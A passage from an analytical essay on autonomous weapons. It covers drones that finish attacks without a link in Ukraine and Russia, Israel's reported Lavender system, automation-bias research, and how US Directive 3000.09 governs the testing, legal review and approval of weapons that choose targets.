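| Wait for a yes, and keep the link until impact | Approves each vehicle and can call off the attack | Drone breaks off | Semi-autonomous |
| Wait for a yes, then finish alone if necessary | Approves each vehicle | Drone breaks off | Semi-autonomous |
| Count silence as a yes after 10 seconds | Has 10 seconds to say no | Drone attacks | Operator-supervised |
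| Approve the area before launch | Nothing after launch | Drone attacks | Autonomous |

A unit can move from the top of this table to the bottom for good reasons. It loses drones to jamming, so it lets them finish attacks that the operator has approved. Then the operator has four drones and can't answer every prompt, so an engineer adds a timer. After a week in which the operator almost never says no, somebody points out that the prompts only cause delay. No one ever proposes to field an autonomous weapon. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely, and this could happen through steps as small as these.

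The timer is the biggest change, because an operator may be silent because they agree, are busy with another drone, have lost the link or are dead. If the link is jammed, the operator can't supervise the drone, even though it is still called operator-supervised.

Letting the drone finish the attack alone is a much smaller concession, but how much smaller depends on how early the operator may approve the attack. Ukrainian target recognition used to work at about 300 metres and now averages one kilometre in combat, or two in good conditions, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarises research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72. If the operator approves an attack at two kilometres and the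 link fails just afterwards, a bus could pull up beside the target during the more than a minute before impact, and nobody could call the drone back.

### Ukraine's drones that finish the attack

Drones in Ukraine now routinely finish attacks after losing contact with their pilots. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a warehouse near the border village of Borysivka, where scouts had seen signs of a Russian drone team. Jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones. A third crew flew a Bumblebee, from a project backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. One man confirmed the building by checking the camera picture against a digital map, and the pilot flipped a switch to hand control to the drone. The Bumblebee lost contact near the ground, kept the warehouse in view and hit the outer wall. It's unclear whether the strike injured anyone.

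The Decoder reports that CSIS found this kind of guidance raises hit rates for small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not on controlled trials, and manufacturers have an interest in a high number, so the true gain may be smaller. Still, a module that costs $50 to $100 would be worth buying at half that improvement. It may also protect bystanders, since a drone that has no guidance and loses its link could come down on them.

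Russia has the same capability on its cheap, mass-produced Molniya drones, one version of which made about 2,200 attacks in September 2025. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* notes that the basic Molniya guidance doesn't classify objects. After the operator locks on to a target, the software follows a moving object that contrasts with its background. If a similar vehicle crosses in front of the target, the tracker could presumably switch to it without signaling any uncertainty.

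In both armies the operator still selects the target in these attacks, so they are semi-autonomous under the US definition.

### The airfield strikes and the Hornet

In June 2025, in an operation it called Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled drones in lorries close to Russian airfields and attacked bombers parked there. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft. According to Dnes.bg, it also said that when some drones lost their signal, AI kept them on the planned route and their warheads went off automatically on detecting a target. Just Security reports that operators still picked the final target groups by hand on their screens.

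These accounts are compatible if the operators had chosen the aircraft before the signal failed. If they had chosen only the airfield, some drones chose which bombers to attack. It is unclear from Ukraine's public description which of these happened. A military airfield is an unusually easy place for a machine to choose targets well, because the targets are large, distinctive and parked, and there are few civilians. Success there is therefore weak evidence that a machine would choose well on a busy road.

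Two descriptions of the Hornet, a longer-range Ukrainian drone, are harder to reconcile. Nick Brown, an analyst at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them toward "a rough target area" over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). That is close to the last row of the table above. Zhluktenko instead describes a drone with a satellite link to its operator and a target lock for when the link drops. Perhaps units use it both ways.

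CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". So a Ukrainian official who praises an autonomous drone may mean one that can steer itself.

### Russia's V2U and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated Ukrainian military intelligence's June 2025 claims about the V2U as conditional. CSIS has since concluded that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. Its best evidence is that Russian engineers removed the mobile-phone modem found in V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of communicating with an operator,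 but they still had an Nvidia computer that ran a trained object detector.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. CSIS describes seven V2Us that left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. It takes this as proof that the drones chose the target as a group, but drones recovered in the following weeks still had modems, so an operator may have redirected these seven. Ukrainian intelligence indicated that a person can fly the V2U using its camera, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. In September 2025, an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, listed V2U attacks that injured people at a market (*Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, 2025), but the monitor classifies press reports and doesn't examine wreckage.

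On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported that AI had guided it without an operator. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, but found cameras and Nvidia computers. One of the computers was unencrypted, and experts said its code showed which targets the drone had learned to attack.

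A missing antenna shows only that nobody steered the drone in flight. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI* points out that it could have followed a programmed route. The case for AI targeting therefore depends mainly on the code, which only Ukrainian specialists have described so far. The Times reporters saw two similar drones but published no picture of the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI targeting.

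Even if every detail is right, "fully autonomous" may overstate the software's role. Investigators believe that an operator sent the drone to this petrol station and that the software then picked out the propane tanks, so the software arguably chose only where to hit a target that a person had selected. The drone missed and struck the wall of a building next door. An approval step might have let someone see who was standing there, but the approval would have come from the same side that had chosen the petrol station as a target.

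| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Drones on both sides finish attacks after the link fails | Soldiers, makers, captured drones, video | Well established |
| Spiderweb drones continued without a signal | Ukrainian statements | Plausible, but who chose each aircraft is unclear |
| Hornets find their own targets | An analyst's description | Disputed by an officer's account |
| Recent V2Us select targets | Drones recovered without modems | Likely, though the examiners were Ukrainian |
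| AI chose the aim point in Zaporizhzhia | Code and wreckage | Strong, but not independently confirmed |

In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with such software still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. That remains true of most drones in the war, but it can no longer be assumed of all of them. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the country is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, though Meduza found no reports of deaths from them.

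### A formation that scatters

A drone with no link has to act on an approval that somebody gave earlier, so it matters how long an approval lasts. Just Security's example of a swarm sent after tanks that scatter shows why. Suppose a commander approves an attack on 12 tanks driving in column on an open road, with no houses nearby. The swarm arrives 20 minutes later and the road is empty. At 20 km/h across country, a tank could have gone almost 7 km in any direction, which leaves an area of about 140 square kilometres where it could be. After five minutes, the area would have been about 9 square kilometres.

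The commander had made two judgements, that these were enemy tanks and that attacking them on that road would do no unacceptable harm. Either can fail without the other:

- A scout drone has followed one tank without a break into an empty wood. Both judgements still hold, and the approval covers it.
- A scout drone has followed another tank into a farmyard. It's certainly one of the 12, so an attack is semi-autonomous under the US definition. But nobody has considered the people in the farmhouse.
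- The swarm lost sight of the column and finds a tank of the right type in a ditch. It may belong to another unit, or the crew may have abandoned it. The software is now choosing by type and place, which makes the weapon autonomous.

If the swarm destroys 13 tanks, at least one was never in the formation.

Armies have always pursued scattered enemies, and a platoon with orders to destroy a tank company doesn't ask permission again each time the tanks move. But the platoon looks again at each tank and can hold its fire. Gunners working from a 20-minute-old sighting can't do this and would shell the empty road, though their shells would at least land where the commander had judged the harm acceptable. The swarm, however, follows the tanks to places that nobody has assessed. Just Security adds that if the swarm then broke the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original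 attack would be responsible.

The approval for each tank should therefore end when the swarm loses track of it. The approval should also set a maximum number of attacks and a minimum distance from buildings. An enemy who learns the distance will park beside houses, which is illegal but will save some tanks. I expect commanders to press for an exception after this first happens. The only defensible exception is case-by-case approval by someone who can see the house.

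### Lavender

Commanders can also keep the approval step but make it so short that it checks very little. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had done this in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, often confirming only that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong.

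The Israeli army rejected this. It called Lavender "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", said its systems help human analysts and don't replace them, and described the reported figures as "baseless in fact", according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. In its reply, the Israeli army confirmed that Lavender exists and that analysts use it. The review time, the error rate and the number of names were still disputed in 2026.

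The Cove article rightly argues that any army that uses AI to propose targets in bulk needs a written procedure for approving them. It concludes from this that the exact figures hardly matter, but they matter a great deal to the people on the list. An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 names means 3,700 people, and 1 per cent means 370.

If the reported figures are right, a shortage of time doesn't fully explain why reviewers spent only 20 seconds on each name. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day could have given all 37,000 names five minutes each in about 19 days. Five minutes is still very little time to decide whether a man belongs to an armed group. Finding him at a given moment is a separate and more urgent task.

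### How far people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid on the same events. Many users also followed wrong advice that their other instruments contradicted.

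Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested something closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They briefly showed people a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in more than half of cases in the laboratory experiment (135 people) and in about two-thirds of cases online (423 people). Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to roughly 50 per cent, which is chance level.

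Neither experiment used trained soldiers, and the second made the task so hard that taking the advice was reasonable for anyone who didn't know how bad the advice was. Training may help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short familiarisation course could therefore give operators just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much.

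### What an approval adds

A reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each target makes 12 decisions an hour, while one who spends 20 seconds makes 180. The Cove describes a hypothetical case in which an officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's AI with a score of 0.94, and the legal adviser has 30 of those seconds.

The table assumes that 10 per cent of the suggestions are wrong and that reviewers never reject a correct one. The shares of errors that reviewers catch are guesses, chosen to illustrate the calculation.

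| | 5 minutes | 90 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per hour | 12 | 40 | 180 |
| Wrong suggestions among them | 1.2 | 4 | 18 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong attacks approved per hour | 0.24 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Wrong share of approved attacks | 2% | 6% | 9% |

Without a reviewer, 10 per cent of the attacks would be wrong, so on these assumptions the 20-second check lowers the error rate by only one percentage point. A unit that wants 180 decisions an hour at 5 minutes each needs 15 reviewers. If it has fewer, it can keep the 5-minute check only by attacking less.

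More time helps only if the reviewer has information that the software lacked, such as a second sensor or the knowledge that it's market day. A reviewer who spends five minutes looking at the same image the software scored will mostly come to agree with the score. The Cove proposes that the operator read out the score, the model's version and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each item before authorising. This would at least reveal when the data are old or come from a partner. The Cove also suggests a second authority for riskier strikes, which would work best if that person decided before hearing the first person's decision.

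Human approval has two other uses even when it catches no errors. First, it records who made the decision, although holding an officer responsible for a recommendation that nobody could check in the time allowed is unfair to the officer and does little for anyone else. Second, it slows the attacks. An army that must spend five minutes on each target will attack fewer people, and commanders in a hurry object to the check for that reason.

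The log can show whether the check is working. If officers have rejected none of 500 suggestions and spent 20 seconds on each, either the software is unusually accurate or they have stopped examining its suggestions.

### When speed is justified

The case for skipping individual approval is strong when the targets are incoming missiles. A missile flying at 1,000 km/h that appears 20 km from a ship arrives in 72 seconds. If ten appear together, checking each one for 20 seconds would take 200 seconds. The crew can switch the guns to automatic or accept that some missiles will hit. The case is also strong because the target is a machine with nobody aboard, it is heading for the ship, and a sailor can stop the guns.

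Attack drones are a less clear case because many are slow. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, can detect a drone up to 4.8 km away and report it within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder. A propeller-driven Shahed flying at about 180 km/h would then still be about 84 seconds from the microphone, which is enough time for four 20-second checks. A person can still decide when one or two drones attack, but not when 50 do. Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* reports that Ukraine is testing autonomous platforms against attack drones.

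Directive 3000.09 reflects this reasoning by exempting operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend crewed ships or occupied bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided they target objects and not people. Each condition limits the argument. The Patriot shootings showed that the argument doesn't cover airspace shared with friendly pilots. An interceptor drone operating 20 km from the base it protects will also encounter helicopters and friendly drones that a gun on the perimeter would never reach.

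The argument also doesn't apply to strikes on launch sites. Destroying the lorry that carries the Shaheds may be the best defence, but the lorry isn't flying at anyone, it has a driver, and it looks like other lorries. A commander usually has minutes to check it, and calling the strike defensive doesn't shorten that time, so the approval step should stay.

Automatic mode should also switch itself off after a set time, such as 15 minutes, unless an officer renews it. A crew has good reason to turn it on during a raid, but tired people can forget to turn it off when the raid ends. Requiring renewal means someone has to look at the sky again before the guns continue operating by themselves.

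## Testing and reviewing the weapon before and after changes

A timer that switches off a weapon's automatic mode after 15 minutes protects people only if it works, and a later software update can accidentally break it. Testers can check whether such a limit holds, and officials can keep the weapon out of service until it does. Directive 3000.09 sets the procedure for US weapons.

### Which weapons need senior approval

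Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through testing and a legal review. Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, or being put into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third signer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

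The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, and fire only at objects
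- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means without physical impact, such as jamming, against objects

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is looser than the one for crewed ships because it doesn't require the attack to be fast or massed. If an uncrewed boat fires on an approaching speedboat, the only people at risk may be those in the speedboat. Whether a speedboat with a crew counts as an object depends on a definition in a separate Pentagon dictionary.

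The example drone needs no senior review while its operator approves each vehicle. If it is changed to count 10 seconds of silence as a yes, the three senior officials must approve it before a unit may use it. No exemption covers this version, because it attacks vehicles on the ground and isn't defending anything. But lowering the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.60 triggers no senior review, because the drone stays semi-autonomous.

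The timing of reviews creates two further gaps. A company that arrives with a finished drone has already made its design choices, so the senior officials may first see the weapon just before it goes to troops, when refusing it is hardest. "Fielding" includes prototypes in operational use, so the Drone Dominance orders can't be exempted from review as prototypes. But it excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments", and Project Agincourt plans to test weapons in combat where possible. A combat trial is both a test and operational use. The sensible reading is that a weapon fired at real people is in operational use, even if the project calls it a test, but the directive doesn't state this explicitly.

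### What the officials must see, and who can waive it

The two approvals require different evidence.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Trials have shown that they can, with the real controls and training |
| Bystanders | The design and the plan for its use account for risks to non-targets | The weapon performs reliably in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures |
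| Testing | Plans exist | Results exist, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Monitoring | Not yet required | A scheme is in place to catch changes in surroundings, data or use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The list is thorough, but the directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of those thresholds, and the officials decide how reliable the weapon has to be, given the consequences of a mistaken attack. The Arms Control Association observed that clearer steps also give developers a road map to approval. That is a problem only if badly tested weapons can be approved, which is hard to judge without minimum thresholds.

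The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the officials who would otherwise sign requests it. A waiver removes the three signatures and the checklist above, but the military must still test the weapon, have lawyers review it and design it for human judgment. The directive doesn't define urgent need, so during a war an official could describe almost any useful weapon as urgent. It also doesn't limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to disclose it.

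It is unclear whether any weapon has ever been through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, in 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to. It suggested that either no programme had met the conditions for review or some had received waivers. In January 2023 an official declined to tell Human Rights Watch and other groups whether that had changed. Programme offices may also have classed their own weapons as exempt. They can ask a Pentagon working group whether a weapon needs review, but they are not required to. The 2023 directive calls for a written record each time an office decides that an exemption applies. An auditor should start with those records, because a weapon wrongly classed as exempt would never reach the senior officials.

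### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the countries that joined it to conduct weapons reviews, which determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires them for buying or modifying any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so a drone that is exempt from senior review still needs a legal review.

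Lawyers reviewing a weapon traditionally ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target. The commander decides later whether a particular attack is lawful. This division works well for a rifle, but an autonomous drone's software will choose targets that the commander never sees, so the review has to cover part of what the commander would normally decide.

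A lawyer reviewing the drone needs to know how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank, on what terrain and in what traffic. Without those figures, the lawyer can confirm that no treaty bans the drone but can't establish that a unit can lawfully use it near a market. The figures also allow the lawyer to approve the drone on conditions, such as using it only where a recent survey found no civilian traffic. Such a condition is a safety constraint, and it has no effect unless the unit's orders include it.

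States review their own weapons and seldom publish the results, so outsiders usually can't verify that a review took place, let alone that it was done well.

### The update due in September 2026

Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and the White House wants the directive reviewed every year. By late November the department did not appear to have published an update. It may have missed the deadline or finished the text without releasing it. In April the military approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, and outsiders learned of the changes in June from Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

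The contents of any update are therefore unknown, and the 2023 text is still the one to work from. The June memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for "rigorous" testing, so officials could cite it for a stricter directive or a looser one. Horowitz told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he wasn't very worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had asked Hegseth what the update would include and had not heard back. When a new text appears, a reviewer should first compare the exemptions, the signatures, the waiver and the rule on what counts as a new weapon, since a small edit to any of them could matter more than a new statement of principle.

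Directive 3000.09 still appears to require that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that Hegseth's January AI strategy "apparently removed" this requirement, but the strategy doesn't mention the directive, and omitting a rule doesn't repeal it. When Trump ordered an update to the directive in June, AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still described the 2023 version as current, including its standard of human judgment. Human Rights Watch's view of the direction of policy is better supported, since the strategy's Barrier Removal Board could waive the standard.

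A Pentagon official overstated what the directive on autonomous weapons requires, telling NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version neither required a human in the loop nor used the phrase. The same is true of the 2023 version. A commander can exercise human judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

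The Pentagon told Bloomberg, when asked about the new targeting doctrine, that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that future wars may require fully autonomous ones. The two don't strictly conflict, because the Pentagon was describing current practice, but its statement is weak evidence of how a weapon that will enter service in 2028 will operate.

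### What a clean test proves

Suppose a supplier shows the example drone 100 civilian vehicles and it attacks none of them. If the drone has probability *p* of wrongly attacking each vehicle, independently of the others, the chance that it attacks none of *n* vehicles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A drone that wrongly attacks 1 vehicle in 100 would still get through 100 vehicles without an error about 37 per cent of the time, so this result is poor evidence that the drone's error rate is below 1 in 100.

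Testers normally ask which error rates a clean run makes implausible. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 times in 100:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 100 vehicles, *p* is 2.95 per cent, so the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. For low error rates, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 vehicles with no wrong attacks, and more if there are any mistakes.

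| Wrong attacks in the test | Trials to show under 3% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 160 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 210 | 630 | 6,300 |

The difference between error rates of 3 per cent and 0.1 per cent becomes clear in a large order. The largest order in the second Drone Dominance contest is for 8,000 drones. If each one passes 10 civilian vehicles while searching, the fleet encounters 80,000. It would wrongly mark 2,400 of them at 3 per cent and 80 at 0.1 per cent, but a test on 100 vehicles without errors is compatible with either rate.

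The table also gives suppliers a reason to leave out failed tests. A drone with a true error rate of 1 per cent has roughly a three in four chance of completing the 100-vehicle test without an error at least once in three attempts. The buyer should therefore require a record of every attempt. If engineers fix a fault after a wrong attack, the count should start again because the fix creates a new version.

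Running many trials is easier than making them independent. Testers could fly the drone past 30 parked vehicles 100 times each and report 3,000 trials. If the drone's mistakes depend mainly on the type of vehicle, this is closer to 30 trials, and the drone could make no mistakes in them even if about one vehicle type in ten would fool it. The result also applies only to similar conditions. Shaya's radar network became far less accurate when the scenery changed, and more trials on the original scenery would not have revealed that.

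Testers can run three thousand trials without destroying a $4,500 drone in each one. They can remove the warhead, fly over ordinary traffic and log which vehicles the software would have attacked. On a road with 60 vehicles an hour, that takes 50 hours, which several drones on different roads could finish in a week. Replaying recorded video to the software costs even less, and the directive encourages simulation wherever feasible. A replay doesn't test a tired operator or a jammed radio link, so it can't replace all the flights.

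A buyer may reasonably accept an error rate above 0.1 per cent, especially if the troops would otherwise call for artillery. But the buyer should choose the rate before the test, because a rate chosen afterwards will tend to be whatever the drone achieved.

### When an update makes old results unusable

Suppose recognition model 4 passes 3,000 trials without a wrong attack. The supplier replaces it with model 5, which passes 100, and reports 3,100 clean trials for the drone. That total is valid only if the update could not have affected how the drone chooses targets. But model 5 now chooses the targets, so only its own 100 trials count, and it could still be wrong 3 per cent of the time.

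Directive 3000.09 requires tests after changes to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It emphasizes operating states, which for the example drone might be searching, waiting for approval and attacking. Testers must examine any new state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require them to test the whole system again. The 10-second timer would be such a change, because it lets the drone go from waiting to attacking without an answer from the operator.

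Retraining the recognition model is easier to overlook. It can alter every choice of target without adding a state or changing the steps between states, so a tester who works only from a diagram of the drone's states would see no difference. The general duty to test changes still covers retraining.

| Change to the example drone | Old results that still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New battery software | Recognition results, if engineers can show that the two programs don't interact | Flight time and safe landing |
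| Threshold raised from 0.90 to 0.95 | Wrong-attack results, as a worst case | How many real tanks the drone now misses |
| Threshold lowered to 0.85 | None as they stand, but testers can recalculate them from saved scores | A sample of new flights |
| "Engineering vehicle" added to the target list | Most results for other types | Diggers, tractors and cranes |
| Model 4 replaced by model 5 | None for recognition | The full wrong-attack test |
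| Silence counts as approval | Recognition results | The whole system, with busy operators and failed links |
| No change, but the unit moves from desert to farmland | None for recognition | The wrong-attack test on farmland |

The case in the last row is easy to miss because the drone itself hasn't changed. The directive covers it by requiring the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings as well as its design.

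Full trials after every update would make a weapon less safe by delaying the update. An enemy can change its camouflage in a week, and a known fault stays in every drone until the new version arrives. Each version could instead be tested overnight on recordings of 3,000 vehicles, with new flights only if the results differ from the previous version's or the recordings can't test the change. The buyer should withhold some recordings from the supplier and replace them regularly. Otherwise the engineers will gradually fit the model to the test, and the score will rise even if the drone is no better in the field.

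### Fewer people to do the checking

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the Pentagon office that independently checks how the services test weapons in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09 the director sets the standards for those tests, approves the plans for the largest programmes and directs retesting after changes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that some of its functions were redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

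The services have their own test organisations, so some overlap with the second office was likely. But a service also wants its weapon to enter production, and the second office is meant to review testing without that interest. The cuts kept every testing requirement but left fewer people to notice when a service tests too little, while the number of weapons with frequently changing software is growing. The Pentagon has since given its new drone office oversight of operational tests for the drones that office buys.

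The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found similar gaps in the oversight of AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten officials who replied said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Any serious look at a targeting tool should find risks, so this is less alarming than it sounds. It would be more useful to know whether the other four officials' teams had looked for them. Four officials also said their requirements did not align with the department's six tenets for responsible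 AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) goes further, reporting that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets.

Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. An autonomous weapon in that position should not be approved, because senior officials must confirm that monitoring is in place before fielding. But the published accounts don't identify the three projects, so it's possible that none is a weapon, and some of the projects were at an early stage. GAO selected the ten projects, so the answers don't show that 30 per cent of all 378 have the same problem. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the memo isn't a department instruction.

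The division meant to help projects follow the tenets had filled only 3 of its 10 posts in February, leaving one person for every 126 projects. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council for resolving common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. Some of those difficulties may have concerned how to interpret the guidance, judging by the example in ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

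This complicates Hegseth's case that such bodies mainly slow things down. A project team that can't find out what a requirement means will either wait or guess. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 applies the push for speed to reviews of weapons that jam or shoot down drones. These weapons often don't need senior review, because they count as either operator-supervised defences or jammers, so the safety and legal reviews may be the only checks from outside the programme.

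Hegseth has good reasons for wanting faster reviews. A base that waits a year for a jammer is undefended all that time, and drones have already killed US soldiers in Kuwait. Under the memorandum, every approval step needs a responsible person, a deadline and a way to take disputes higher. If an office hasn't answered a request within 30 days, the secretary's staff must hear about it. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that a task force will also keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. These records should help reviewers be thorough as well as fast.

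The measures that ExecutiveGov describes can each save real work, but some could also let a changed weapon through.

| Measure | What it saves | How a changed weapon could get through |
|---|---|---|
| No repeat safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk | The Army and Navy both reviewing one gun | The supplier describes a new recognition model as routine |
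| Officials must use clearances and test results from other services or agencies | Repeating paperwork at every base | Results from a desert base clear a gun beside a town |
| Interim approval where tests point to low or manageable risk | Waiting for the final documents | The unit keeps renewing the approval while the software changes |
| Legal review within 10 days of receiving the required information | Weeks in a queue | Lawyers accept a supplier's summary because they have no time to question it |
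| No extensive legal review for equipment that isn't a weapon, such as passive sensors | Legal reviews of microphones | The sensor's software picks targets for an automatic gun |

Sharing results between services is mostly a good idea. If the hardware, software and surroundings are the same, a second review adds little except delay. The exception for material changes is risky because people often can't know whether a change creates a new risk until they test it. Hegseth could fix this by listing changes that always count as material, including a new recognition model, a lower threshold, a longer target list, a different approval step and a move to a place with more people or aircraft. Reviewers could then approve a new battery without debate.

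Ten days is enough for a lawyer to review a net gun, and perhaps a familiar missile with a new bracket, but it is very short for software that chooses what to shoot. The ten days don't begin until the lawyers have the required information, so what counts as required matters more than the deadline. Even thirty days wouldn't be enough if a brochure met the requirement, but ten may be workable if the lawyers must receive the error rate, the number of trials and the version tested.

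The memorandum also makes refusing harder than approving. A rejection needs a signed explanation and goes to the task force. In the corrected copy of 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent. No matching record for the risks of approval appears in either account. An official who doubts a gun is ready must defend a refusal to a task force whose job is to speed things up, but can approve the gun and hear no more unless something goes wrong. Requiring a signed reason for every decision would take a few minutes and hold approvals and refusals to the same standard.

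The November correction also changed the lawyers' role. The September version had a deputy general counsel attached to the new drone office coordinate legal support and help with a fielding review. The corrected version drops both provisions and instead requires military organisations to send completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon has not explained the change, which may only correct an organisational chart, and the legal reviews remain. But they now reach the department's top lawyers through the task force, which is responsible for removing delays, and it is unclear whether anyone still has to coordinate a final review before fielding.

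### Signs that a review has become a formality

Any of the following may have an innocent explanation. Several together suggest that officials are approving weapons without examining them:

- The approval is older than the final test report, or the report covers a different software version from the one in the delivered drones.
- The report gives a success rate but not the number of trials, the number of different vehicles or the attempts that failed.
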